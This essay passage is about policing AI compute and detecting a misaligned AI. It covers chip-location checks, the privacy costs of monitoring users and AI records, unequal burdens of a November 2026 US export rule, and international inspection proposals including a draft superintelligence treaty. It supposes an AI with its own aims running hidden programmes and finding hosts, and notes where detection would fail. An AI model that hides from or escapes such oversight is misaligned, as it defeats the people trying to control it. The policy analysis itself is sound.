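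The example also covers only how hidden programmes are found. Most of the 73 true cases would probably belong to smugglers, fraudsters or governments. If an AI with its own aims was behind one in 50, the list would include only one or two such cases, and the investigators would still have to recognise them.

### Privacy and unequal burdens

A check on a chip's location need not reveal anything about the user's work. Nvidia opposes "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the bill requires nothing that would stop a chip from working. This reasonably answers the fear that a foreign government could switch the chips off, but a registry of chip locations would still be sensitive if it leaked.

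Reading what people ask an AI is much more intrusive. Scher's catalogue of 28 methods includes automatic checks on users' requests and the AI's answers, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Automatic checks could send only suspicious cases to human reviewers, but people would have to trust whoever decided what counted as suspicious.

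Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, and it would be more useful for recognising an AI with its own aims. But an AI's records contain its users' plans, trade secrets and personal information, so an inspector who reads them to monitor the AI usually sees its users' private information too.

Monitoring would burden some companies more than others. A large cloud company can afford a department to investigate its customers, while a small one may have to turn away any customer whose business looks complicated. Honest start-ups would find it harder to rent computers or buy equipment, particularly if they came from a country that banks and suppliers already distrusted.

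The American rule of November 2026 treats countries unequally too. It requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials consider the risk of smuggling higher there. Qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the sale. So a Brazilian data-centre company may need a licence when an American competitor in the same city does not. This difference is hard to defend as protection against a misaligned AI, which could find a host in either company.

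### Who may inspect whom?

A national rule applies only within that country unless other countries agree to enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI. They divide enforcement into controlling the chips that inspectors already monitor, making sure that newly made chips enter the monitoring system, and finding hidden chips. The proposals focus most on controlling monitored chips.

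New chips should be the easiest to track, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines needed to produce them. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, though the chips already in it might keep working for years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as AI needs less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail first.

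One of the eight proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty that Scher helped to write. It would require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100s, but satellites reliably detect only groups of around 10,000 or more. The draft would therefore also use interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence and sting operations, in which investigators pose as buyers or sellers of unmonitored chips. According to the draft, international inspectors could do less than national authorities and might interview people mainly to spot-check what a government had reported.

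Scher's later paper suggests ways to make inspections more acceptable. A researcher's own government could supervise an interview, and an international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve a search. The treaty banning chemical weapons already allows short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse, but no country has requested one. Governments may hesitate because an inspection could embarrass them if it found nothing, or lead to a similar demand in return.

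Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that law, commerce and national sovereignty may limit inspections before technology does. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen after inspectors find a violation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but Scher, who works there, is uncertain how easily governments could verify one.

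These proposals are mainly designed to catch a government or company that knows it is cheating. An unwitting government could sign the treaty in good faith, declare everything it knew about and answer the inspectors truthfully. The inspectors would then have to examine the AI itself and its work for ministries and companies. Few governments would let foreigners do that, and the smaller ones would want to know whether the United States and China had agreed to the same inspections.
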